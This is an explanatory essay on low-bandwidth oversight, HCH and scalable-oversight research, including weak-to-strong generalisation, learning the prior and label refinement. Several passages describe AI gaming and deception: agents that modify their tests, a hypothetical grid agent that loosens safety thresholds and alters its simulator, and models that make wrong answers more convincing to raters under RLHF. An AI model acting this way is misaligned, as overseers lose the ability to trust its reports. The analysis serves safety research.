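This limit applies to a scorer that learns only from comparisons made beforehand. In the theory behind it, the quality of one reply can't be inferred from the quality of another. The limit doesn't apply to an overseer who reasons about each new candidate. But Christiano's method distils the overseer's judgements into a model, and a long search against that model could hit the same limit unless the overseer keeps checking what the search finds.

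Combining several reward models can restrain the search, as can keeping the choice close to what the model would normally say. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both methods and reports varying success. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of ordinary best-of-N still rises and then falls as N grows, while a method that penalises unfamiliar replies keeps improving. The paper criticises earlier methods for rejecting better replies that are only slightly unusual. This criticism matters especially for a search meant to replace insight, because a new idea is unfamiliar by definition. Penalising unfamiliar candidates lowers the risk of an attack, but it also makes the search less likely to find new ideas.

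### Very strong search against a fixed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider what happens when the search is almost unlimited. Their agent knows how the world works and picks the course of action whose outcome scores highest on a fixed objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains at least

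D/A bits

of information about what people want. A is the largest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D depends on how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. If D is 2 bits and A is one in a billion, the objective needs two billion bits. For a realistic coding agent, they suggest that a single outcome could take terabytes to describe, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of them.

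A low-bandwidth overseer supplies very little information by comparison. A lookup table with 10⁸ entries, each a 26.6-bit reply, holds about 330 megabytes. If the evaluator's judgements came only from that table, they would contain far less information than estimated for the coding agent.

However, the theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about other outcomes, except perhaps those in the same narrow group. Christiano hopes instead that a small core of reasoning can work out the value of outcomes nobody has considered. If such a core exists, the theorem's assumption is wrong for the overseers he has in mind, but otherwise the table is far too small. The theorem therefore clarifies the disagreement without resolving whether such a core exists.

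More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits an objective may contain, at least one objective of that size does some good if the agent optimises it weakly enough. This agrees with the experiments on reward models, where a short search improved the results and a long one undid the improvement.

### Search with a mechanical checker

Search is much safer when a program can check the result. Yano and colleagues used data that include formal proofs and solutions to programming contests as well as ordinary mathematics problems. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, and extra attempts never make the result worse. If the scorer is imperfect and its scores follow a bell curve, the chance of failure shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, even when the scores of correct answers are more spread out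 than those of incorrect ones.

Formal proof fits low-bandwidth oversight unusually well. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, so persuasive text in the proof has no effect on the verdict. The proof can run to millions of lines, but the overseer reads only the verdict, which is a single bit. The overseer can therefore accept a solution they could not have thought of or understood, without being exposed to it.

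The overseer must still know what the proof proves. Suppose the task is to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but someone has defined "prime" to include every odd number. The statement then has a one-line proof, since any even number n is 1 plus n − 1. A search that tries short proofs first will find this one long before anything interesting, and the checker will correctly accept it. The faulty definition may be only a few words long, so limited overseers could perhaps catch it, but they would have to read it alongside the statement it affects.

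Tests for ordinary programs are weaker than proofs because they cover only some inputs. If one candidate program in a billion is correct and one in a million is wrong but passes all the tests, 99.9% of the programs that pass are wrong. The attack formula gives the same result when faulty programs take the place of attacks. Better tests lower this proportion, but a longer search doesn't change it.

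Agents have also tampered with the scorer itself, for example by modifying the tests meant to judge their code. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and could cause serious harm this way. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing regular simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing. A checker is useful only if the system it checks can't change it and if the solutions that pass are ones people actually want. Both conditions are much easier to meet for a theorem than for an electricity grid or a transit system.

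### Searching for a hypothesis

Many important questions come with data but no mechanical way to check an answer. For these, Christiano later proposed searching for a hypothesis that explains the data, with people judging how plausible the hypothesis is. He calls this "learning the prior", because a prior is a set of beliefs about what is likely before seeing the evidence.

The proposal addresses a weakness of ordinary training. A neural network can fit its training data in many ways, and the details of the network and the training method determine which one it learns. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise dog breeds from labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow. The model may learn to identify a husky by the many white pixels in the lower half of the picture. This rule works perfectly on the labelled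 photos but fails on new photos of huskies on grass. A person would find the rule absurd and would judge the breed by the dog itself.

The method uses that preference. It searches for a text z, such as a guide to dog breeds, that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the guide. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who relies on the guide would give photo x its correct label y, and the sum covers all the labelled photos. In outline, the method works like this:

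1. People compare pairs of guides for plausibility, and judge how likely various labels are given a photo and a guide.
2. Two models learn to imitate these judgements.
3. A search uses the models to find the guide with the highest total, while people supply new judgements about the guides it is currently considering.
4. People use the winning guide to label a sample of the new photos, and a final model learns to imitate their labels.

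The final model trains on the same kind of photos that it will later label, so nobody has to trust it to extend a rule from snow to grass. The guide, which people have judged, does that instead. Each judgement involves only one photo, so nobody has to study the whole dataset.

Suppose people assign a prior probability of one in 100 to a description of the dog and one in 100,000 to the rule about white pixels. The table shows the totals when a person using the dog description gives each correct label a probability of 95%. Higher (less negative) totals are better.

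| Labelled photos | Probability of the correct label under the snow rule | Total for the dog description | Total for the snow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | −9.7 | −16.6 |
| 100 | 99% | −9.7 | −12.5 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −55.9 | −21.6 |

When the two guides fit the photos about equally well, the human prior decides between them. But if the snow rule fits slightly better, perhaps because some of the dogs are facing away from the camera, a thousand photos are enough to outweigh the prior. The method copies Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence should work this way. Still, this means the prior can't protect against a misleading pattern that runs through a very large dataset and fits it better than the truth does, unless people find the pattern almost impossible to believe.

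If a model were trained to make predictions and explain them, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious, nothing would force the explanations to match the model's real reasons. In Christiano's method, people make the predictions using z, so a guide that leaves out the real reasons will lead to bad predictions and won't be selected.

The same weakness of networks could have worse effects than mislabelled dogs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a model that predicts well during training but stops doing so once it expects no further correction. Christiano traces this failure, like the simpler ones, to networks having the "wrong universal prior". His method should give the right behaviour on average, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. One reader imagined a model that trains on N questions, answers 10N more in use, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N)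 each time. It would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophe and about a 63% chance of causing at least one in use. Christiano accepted the point and would rely on worst-case training to deal with such failures.

The search also has to compete with ordinary training, but Christiano thinks finding z could be much harder than training a network directly. Training adjusts a network's weights by small amounts in whatever direction reduces the error, and there is no equivalent way to improve a text. He and Barnes suggest that people could propose guides and changes to them, and that a model could learn to imitate these proposals. Some knowledge may also be very hard to put into words. People learn to recognise a breed much more easily from a few pictures than from a description, and it is even less clear what a useful written guide to protein folding would look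 like. Barnes calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

### When the hypothesis is too long to read

For any serious task, z would be very long. Christiano considers texts of trillions of words, far too long for a person to read or for a computer to search through directly. Even the sentence "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" would be too long for a low-bandwidth overseer, since it has 13 words and Christiano's upper limit allows about eight.

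One answer is to have a model give the word at any position in z that someone asks about, so that nobody ever has to write z out. Christiano prefers to represent z as a tree, in which each complicated object points to slightly simpler ones until the pieces are short enough for a person to read. Amplification or debate would then find the few pieces that matter for a particular question, so the person could make a prediction while understanding almost nothing else in z.

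Judging the plausibility of such a text is harder than using it. Its parts can interact in complicated ways, so people can't judge the whole by adding up separate judgements of each part. Two chapters might each seem reasonable but contradict each other, and a worker who saw only one wouldn't notice. People could instead judge whether a change makes the whole text more or less plausible, but someone would still have to find the chapters it affects.

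A long z can also conceal an attack. The search tries a huge number of texts and keeps the one with the highest total, so a passage that tricks people into overrating its plausibility has an advantage. A complicated hypothesis could even contain a process with its own goals, which predicts well in order to gain influence. Christiano argues that such a process would have to think about how to subvert the system, and that evaluators could find it if they can split up the task of understanding those thoughts. The attack formula then applies to hypotheses, with q as the share of harmful ones that the evaluators miss.

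Barnes describes another option, in which z is a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears. A blind person could then label photos by checking which detectors respond, without written instructions for finding an ear from individual pixel values. The search should be much easier because it can start from an already trained network.

It is hard to make sure that the notes are true. Someone could label the snow detector "husky detector", and the label would fit the original photos just as well. The people who judge plausibility would have to notice that the detector responds only to snow, not to the ears, tail or coat. That is manageable for a few detectors, but it's an open question whether any set of notes could make a whole network clear enough for people to use everything it has learned.

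Christiano has moved towards this version. He now expects z to resemble the structure of the unaligned network it has to compete with and to be about as large as that network's weights. His main reservation is that finding such a z seems very hard and may partly restate the original problem.

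## Learning from people who may be mistaken or manipulated

A search can produce new ideas, but it is a slow way to recover what other people already know. A group of limited overseers that has lost its knowledge of French would do better to ask a translator, which Christiano's plan allows. But translators and other experts make mistakes, and an attacker may have manipulated them, so the group needs a policy for when to believe them.

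### Asking an outsider

Suppose a user wants to know whether a 150-word letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Every sentence is polite, but the letter moves from the death to an unpaid invoice within two lines, and anyone who read it through would see the problem. No low-bandwidth worker may read it through. The group could handle the request like this:

1. The workers decide whether the answer is worth the risk of showing the letter to somebody.
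2. An outside reader sees the whole letter and says whether the tone is right.
3. The workers treat the reply as evidence and weigh it against other readers' replies and this reader's past record.
4. If such replies keep proving useful, the model learns from them and no longer has to ask every time.

The reader in this example is not an overseer, because the reply counts only as much as the workers decide it should.

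A simple formula describes the risk the workers have to weigh. If an honest reply does an amount of good b, a corrupted reply does an amount of harm c, and the probability of corruption is p, then asking is worthwhile when

p < b / (b + c).

If a bad reply does no more harm than a good one does good, as may be true for a letter, the group can accept a p of up to 50%. If a bad reply does a thousand times as much harm, p has to be below about one in a thousand. Lessons about when to defer to the user probably carry that sort of risk, because a false one would affect everything the system did afterwards. The group therefore needs its most trustworthy sources for these lessons, which are also the knowledge Dai most expects it to lack.

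When workers have learned something about what the user values, Christiano wants them to ask what they should do given that it is only their best guess. This would make a false lesson less harmful, because workers who remember they are guessing still have a reason to check with the user.

Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that outside sources bring back the original dilemma. If the group shows people large inputs, such as the whole letter, an attack hidden in the input may corrupt them and what the group learns from them. If it shows them only small inputs, they can't use the knowledge that made them worth asking. For example, a reader who sees only "with deepest sympathy" will say the tone is fine. Dai also doubted that such literal-minded workers would add much, since developers could train a model on the experts' work directly.

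The dilemma is a little less strict than this, because a large question doesn't need a large answer. The outside reader can see all 150 words and reply with a single yes or no. A corrupted reader can still give a wrong answer but can't pass on the argument that corrupted them. This protects the workers, but it helps less with a skill like translation, where the reply has to be a whole sentence. The group can also study work that people did before any attacker had a reason to interfere, such as a bilingual edition printed in 1950, but that won't settle questions about new material, such as a letter written last week.

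Language models have also changed the problem since 2018. During pretraining, their initial training, they learn to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people who could see whole sentences and documents. A model may therefore know French before an overseer gives it any labels. Developers have, in effect, already let it learn from people who may be mistaken or manipulated, without a policy for when to trust them. The overseer then only has to get the model to apply what it knows to the task, and unreliable labels may be good enough for that.

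### Why the labels are wrong

How far unreliable labels can go depends on the cause of the mistakes. Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11,

which is about 92%. But if all eleven learned the subject from the same faulty textbook, they give the same answers, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

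Most groups fall somewhere in between. In the second row of the table, a common misconception makes everyone wrong on 20% of the questions, and on the other questions each person is right 87.5% of the time. In the last row, an attacker has found an input that makes everyone give the wrong answer.

| Cause of the mistakes | One person | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 70% | 92% | Over 99.99% |
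| A common misconception, plus independent slips | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone makes the same mistakes | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| An attack that moves everyone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Asking more people removes only the mistakes they make independently. These mistakes make people disagree, so developers can notice them. Shared mistakes produce no disagreement, but developers can find them by testing people on questions with known answers. An attack can escape both checks because the attacker can leave the answers to the test questions unchanged.

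### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what a capable model learns from a supervisor who knows less than it does. They worked at OpenAI and used a small model in place of a human supervisor. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
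2. They trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, which is

(trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels reaches 81%, and the ceiling is 90%, the strong model has recovered 21 of 30 points, or 70% of the gap. A model that only matched its supervisor would recover none of the gap.

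A student model can outperform its only teacher if the teacher's mistakes are hard to imitate. Suppose a labeller sorts 1,000 film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and gets 100 of them wrong at random. A model that learns to sort the reviews correctly will agree with 900 of the labels, and no simple rule can do better, because the mistakes follow no pattern. But if the 100 mistakes are all sarcastic reviews that the labeller took literally, a model that also takes sarcasm literally will agree with all 1,000 labels. Training then rewards the model for repeating the labeller's mistake. In early experiments with different kinds of error, Burns and colleagues found better results when the errors were harder for the student to imitate.

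Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models overtook long ago, so the exact numbers matter less now than the pattern. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. On the data used for training ChatGPT's reward model, where the task is to predict which of two replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This task is the closest of the three to overseeing an AI system, so its poor results are a reason not to rely on the language datasets alone.

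Burns and colleagues greatly improved results on language tasks by rewarding the student during training for making confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the widest gap between supervisor and student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change did not help in every setting. It favors the student's predictions over the supervisor's labels, which makes sense only when the student's predictions are better.

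A student can also learn its supervisor's mistakes too well. With unlimited data, a model that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every mistake and recover nothing. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much more capable than its supervisor: accuracy rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovery on language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on theoretical grounds, against training the strong model too long on weak labels, and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective.

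### Why small models may be poor stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the results might be too optimistic. One is that a large model may learn to copy human mistakes much more easily than the peculiar errors of a small model. Larger students copied fewer of the small model's mistakes, apparently because these were hard to imitate. But a large model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it can probably predict very well how people go wrong, and may learn to say what a person would say.

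Their other reason is that pretraining text contains plenty of good chess and sound reasoning, so the strong model had already trained on examples of human-level performance before it received any weak labels. Nobody has written examples of performance beyond human level, so those abilities may be harder to bring out.

The second reason is less of a problem for low-bandwidth oversight than for overseeing superhuman systems, because much of what the impoverished overseer loses, including French, is ordinary human knowledge that pretraining text contains. The first reason applies fully. A low-bandwidth overseer's mistakes would cluster on inputs whose meaning depends on the whole, such as the condolence letter, rather than occur at random, and a model could easily learn the rule "judge each sentence separately".

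### Learning which labels to trust

If only some labels are reliable, developers can try to train on those alone. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this with a small network that uses the weak teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The network learns from one set of questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's labels on different sets in the same format. The strong student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

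The table shows results for a student with 13 billion parameters and a teacher with one billion, averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions. The teacher was right 43.1% of the time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained student's score, as shown in the third column. The last column uses the formula of Burns and colleagues, which measures recovery from the teacher's score.

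| What the student trained on | Accuracy | Recovery from the untrained student | Recovery from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Weak labels with high trust scores | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Trusted labels were almost as useful as correct ones. In five of eight pairings of teacher and student, the difference was too small to detect, and in one the trusted labels did significantly better. The last column also shows a weakness in the older measure. The untrained student "recovers" 81% of the gap because it is already much better than its teacher. A high score on that measure can therefore reflect the student's existing ability more than the effect of training.

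The gain was smaller in mathematics. A student that started at 18.9% reached 26.0% with unfiltered labels, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with correct ones.

A network like this is close to the policy that Christiano's group needs, since it learns when to rely on an unreliable source. But it reads the source's internal activations, which is impossible with a human translator. With people, it would have to use visible signs such as confidence or agreement with others, and filters based on these signs usually did worse in the experiments. The network also became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It learned to recognise a model's ordinary mistakes, but an expert whom an attacker has deceived may look just like one who is right.

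### Repairing the examples

Developers usually train a chatbot first on people's demonstrations and then on their comparisons between answers. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied what happens when both are unreliable. They found that the comparisons helped little when used in the common way, through direct preference optimization (DPO).

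DPO trains the model towards answers that people prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. When comparisons are unreliable, a small penalty lets the model exploit the judges' mistakes, much as a long search exploits a flawed reward model. A large penalty prevents this but also stops the model from unlearning errors it picked up from the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues found that only a narrow range of penalties helped.

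Their alternative uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the other half, so that it can't repeat mistakes it has memorised.
4. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the original demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the whole set per round, then train a fresh model on the result and repeat.

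Suppose that 60% of the demonstrations and 70% of the new answers are right, independently of each other. Both are right in 42% of pairs, and exactly one is right in 46%. If the judge picks the right one 65% of the time, and there is no limit on replacements, the share of correct demonstrations rises from 60% to

42% + 0.65 × 46% ≈ 72%.

The judge can be wrong quite often and still improve the data. But if the wrong answers are more persuasive, so that the judge picks the right one only 35% of the time, the share of right answers in the data falls to 58%. Further rounds would train new models on the persuasive mistakes.

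In tests with small models as judges, this method beat DPO on mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following. Ye and colleagues also tried it with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One person explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest that isn't on any map. Another person replaced this with a model's correct explanation. The trained model improved over two rounds, while DPO's progress levelled off or stayed slow. People accepted fewer replacements in the second round, perhaps because the answers had become harder to judge in the time allowed.

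The human study is good evidence that hurried people can correct each other's slips with a model's help. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, it is weaker evidence about tasks that people can't do even with unlimited time. The results resembled those of their simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that even hurried people found the answers fairly easy to compare.

### Labels without a supervisor

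Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, remove human labellers altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. The score for a set is

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

The sum is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from the others. The term I counts contradictions, such as rating reply A better than B and also B better than A. Without it, the search might give every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless. The number α sets the balance between the sum and I.

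The search starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model predicts as most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less and less often. The search can also return to earlier examples, so even starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

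Models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% at checking mathematical solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions. The method scored 68.0% at predicting which of two replies people would find more helpful and harmless, while training on individual people's labels gave 65.5%. It scored 79.7% at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with about 60% for people.

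Wen and colleagues then used a reward model trained on such labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison partly depends on that model's accuracy.

The method fails when the model cannot guess what people want. Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When told only to choose the better poem, the model did no better than chance. This matters for Dai's problem because he wants the overseer to know many of a user's preferences that general reading would not reveal.

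*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such results. It treats this method, debate and some other methods as searches for behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability, and proves that the search succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the source of the data. Success therefore depends on the model's prior. If that prior contains a consistent but slanted concept of "harmless", the search will find labels with the same slant.

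Removing the labellers prevents an attack from corrupting them, but it also removes an independent check on the model. Wen and colleagues say that people still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended. Developers therefore still need an overseer they can trust to check the model's interpretation.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

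Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but many experts can say that the answer lies outside their own. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such replies.

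Their protocol assigns one expert to each of the K possible answers. For each question, it picks an expert at random and asks whether the answer is theirs. If the expert says no, the protocol records that this option is wrong. A system that answers incorrectly will choose the excluded option one time in K − 1, on average. If the system avoids the excluded option in a share q of cases, its accuracy is therefore

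A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose each question has four options and the system avoids the excluded one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, because a system that is wrong on 30% of questions should pick the excluded option on a third of those, or 10% of all questions.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the method needs more replies. Matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes

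n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

exclusions. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is nearly four times as many, but with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many. The method accordingly did well on medical abstracts, where it estimated 68.8% and ordinary labels gave 70.4%. It did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, with estimates of 10.8% and 19.4% and a typical error of about 16 points in the first. Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide an automated search for better ways of combining AI models, and the results beat several hand-designed systems.

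Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the correct answers instead of collecting them from experts. Experts would sometimes exclude the right option, and the formula magnifies such mistakes. With four options, if 5% of the exclusions are wrong, a system that is 70% accurate appears to be 61% accurate, and a perfect system appears to be 85% accurate. Experts could also make the same mistake. For example, every cardiologist might rule out a rare heart disease because it looks like something else, and asking more cardiologists would not help.

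The protocol partly fits low-bandwidth oversight because each reply is a single bit, like the outside reader's verdict on the letter. But the expert reads the entire case before replying, and anyone who can write the case can try to mislead every expert who sees it.

### Critics who don't know the answer

Weak supervisors may also be more useful as critics than as judges. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem. It may just point out that the answer ignores one of the conditions, as a client might tell an architect that a plan has no space for bicycles.

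With a critic about a quarter of its size, a strong model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% at following detailed instructions. On difficult science questions, its score on a single attempt rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. A pair of models that reason at length before answering solved 45 of 60 competition problems with criticism and 43 without.

Some of this improvement may come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them with other answers. On the instruction-following test, the strong model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 88.0% of prompts, compared with 77.8% when it received no critique and made no revision. They did not test revision without a critique, which would have separated the effect of a second try from that of the critique. But on the science questions, the quality of the critique mattered. Over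 16 attempts, the model found a right answer to 90.4% of the questions with the usual critiques, 83.3% with the harmful ones and 83.8% with none.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critic. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. One copy of the model was given the critique and another was not, and training moved the second copy's word predictions towards the first's. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on instructions. On science questions it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data but fell to 39.3% after ten.

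The main obstacle to using this method for oversight is the filter, because the filter relies on knowing whether the revised answer is correct. On tasks nobody can check, developers would need another way to recognise a good critique. The critic also has to read the strong model's whole answer, so a misleading answer could produce a misleading critique.

### Training on approval

In all of these methods, the supervisor's mistakes exist before training begins, but training can also create new ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train it to earn higher ratings. The model can earn them by giving better answers or by making bad answers look better, which is called deceptive inflation.

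Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve of 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is then 65%. The table shows two changes that would each raise this to 70%.

| Change | Share of answers that are right | Approval of wrong answers | Approval overall | Share of ratings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| More right answers | 60% | 40% | 70% | 78% |
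| More convincing wrong answers | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Training rewards a model equally for answering more accurately and for making its wrong answers more convincing to raters. If the questions are too hard for the model to answer more accurately, training will push it towards being more convincing. The developer then sees approval rise while the raters get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

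Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that several of them co-wrote, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, as an example of models learning to exploit flaws in human feedback. Jin and colleagues describe a related 2025 result by Yang and others, in which strong models passed weak supervision on prompts the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on prompts it didn't. A test using only prompts the supervisor understood would have missed this misalignment, just as the check with known answers can miss an attack.

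This makes it risky to treat success with mistaken supervisors as evidence about manipulated ones. The weak models and hurried people in these experiments made ordinary mistakes, and nobody chose inputs to corrupt them. Such an attack would also be hard to detect from average accuracy. In the earlier example, the trained model scored 81% and recovered 70% of the gap. If an attacker could make it give a harmful answer to one question in a thousand, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points, and it would still recover 69.7% of the gap.

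## How the reasoning compares with a person's

Searches, debates and borrowed labels may recover much of the performance lost under a low-bandwidth overseer, but they don't work the way a person thinks. Saunders concluded in 2018 that it is misleading to describe low-bandwidth oversight as an AI system learning from humans how to reason. People first have to work out how to reason explicitly, in steps of a few words, and the system then learns those steps. The difference from human thinking matters for safety as well as ability, because one of the main arguments for trusting such systems was that they would think like people.

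### Why human reasoning seemed safer

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, made that argument in 2017. He was assessing MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design", which tries to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. The case for this work was that developers without such a description will make many mistakes, and even small mistakes in an advanced system could be disastrous. Dewey was about 75% confident that training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising.

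He thought this approach would handle unforeseen problems better. A formal design requires researchers to notice and solve every critical reasoning problem before they build the system. A system that learns from people also picks up the rules of thumb and sanity checks they use when they don't know which theory is right. It could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse.

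Suppose a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list. A planner that minimises the number of names may delete some of them, unless a programmer thought to forbid it. A system that reasons like a hospital manager would stop at the step "remove patients without treating them", even without a rule against it.

Dewey also hoped that such systems would recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people more often. They wouldn't have to imitate human judgement perfectly. He quoted Christiano's image of a huge crater with the right behaviour at its centre, surrounded by "good enough" behaviours such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating them. A system that lands anywhere in the crater should eventually reach the centre.

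Dewey admitted that his arguments were loose and that learned rules might make it harder to align a system much more powerful than people. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that some early design choices look minor but are very hard to undo. His example was how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice programmers made in the early 1970s that still causes security holes. Dai added that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it.

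Low-bandwidth oversight lacks two things that Dewey's argument relies on. First, a manager can object to a step only if they can see its purpose, and a worker who compares two pointers usually can't. Second, Dewey assumed that a system would not look for extreme cases unless people endorsed doing so. A group that replaces insight with a search through billions of candidates will come across plans that no manager would have considered.

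### Three pictures of the human's role

Saunders later described three ways to imagine the human in HCH, and they differ in who is responsible for safety.

In the simplest case, Bob takes jobs on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. He reads a question of ordinary length, thinks briefly, asks other workers whatever seems useful and combines their replies. Safety comes from Bob's good intentions and his use of human concepts. Other people can also monitor his messages because he writes them in ordinary language. Nobody has to foresee particular mistakes, since Bob and his colleagues should notice them as they arise.

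A lookup table replaces Bob. A safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that it claims cover all human reasoning, along with the subquestions to ask for each one and some simple code for combining the answers. Safety comes from the team's expertise, proofs about the system and demonstrations that it works. The team has to foresee every mistake, or at least have a way to find and fix it.

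Alice's team could instead write a manual on how to split questions safely and give it to Bob, who studies it and applies its rules while the team monitors his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows roughly what he will do. The system needs Bob only because a full lookup table would be too large to write down, so Saunders calls him a compressed lookup table. Safety again comes mostly from the team's preparation, and the team has to foresee most mistakes, including the ways Bob might misapply the rules.

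Saunders compares this to translation. Nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them. However, a translator relies on skill that no manual contains. Bob will be nearly as literal as the table unless he relies on similar skill when he splits questions, but Alice can't check that skill by reading her own manual, so she has to trust her experiments.

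Saunders thinks that picturing the human in HCH as a hired worker doesn't fully explain why HCH might be safe. As the tree grows, well-meaning workers could hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident, for example by carrying out a program hidden in a text. He would find it hard to trust a system protected only by their good sense. Alice's team can at least study such dangers beforehand.

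### Who has to foresee the mistakes

Dai objected that the table and the manual remove what had made people like Dewey optimistic. If Bob only stands in for a table, the researchers again have to solve every critical reasoning problem before the system runs. Another commenter said that both ideas sounded like old-fashioned AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand, and that HCH then seemed to simplify the problem much less than people had hoped.

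Saunders partly agreed, but thought that Alice's team could correct mistakes in ways that a formal theory cannot. Suppose a worker asks "Is [2] later then [3]?", with "then" instead of "than". Bob will understand the question anyway. A table that contains only the correct spelling will fail, but the team can generate misspelled versions automatically and give them the same entry as the correct one. A question of 20 letters has 500 versions with one wrong letter, so covering them all would grow the table from 100 million entries to about 50 billion. The team would also have to exclude misspellings that change the meaning, since "Is it a cat?" is one letter away from "Is it a car?"

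Bob can correct much less when he sees only a few words, as Saunders conceded. In the earlier example of a newspaper article about a bank failure, one worker saw only "1931" and confirmed that it was a year. If the article had said that customers were queuing outside 1931 Elm Street, the worker would still have confirmed that it was a year, and the table would have returned the same answer, although anyone who read the sentence would have known that it was an address.

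Saunders suggested that the team could add a thousand sanity-check questions to flag when something has gone wrong, such as whether a supposed year comes before the name of a street. He concluded that the problem could be easier than MIRI's but would still be tricky, because the team needs processes that can correct every way reasoning goes wrong.

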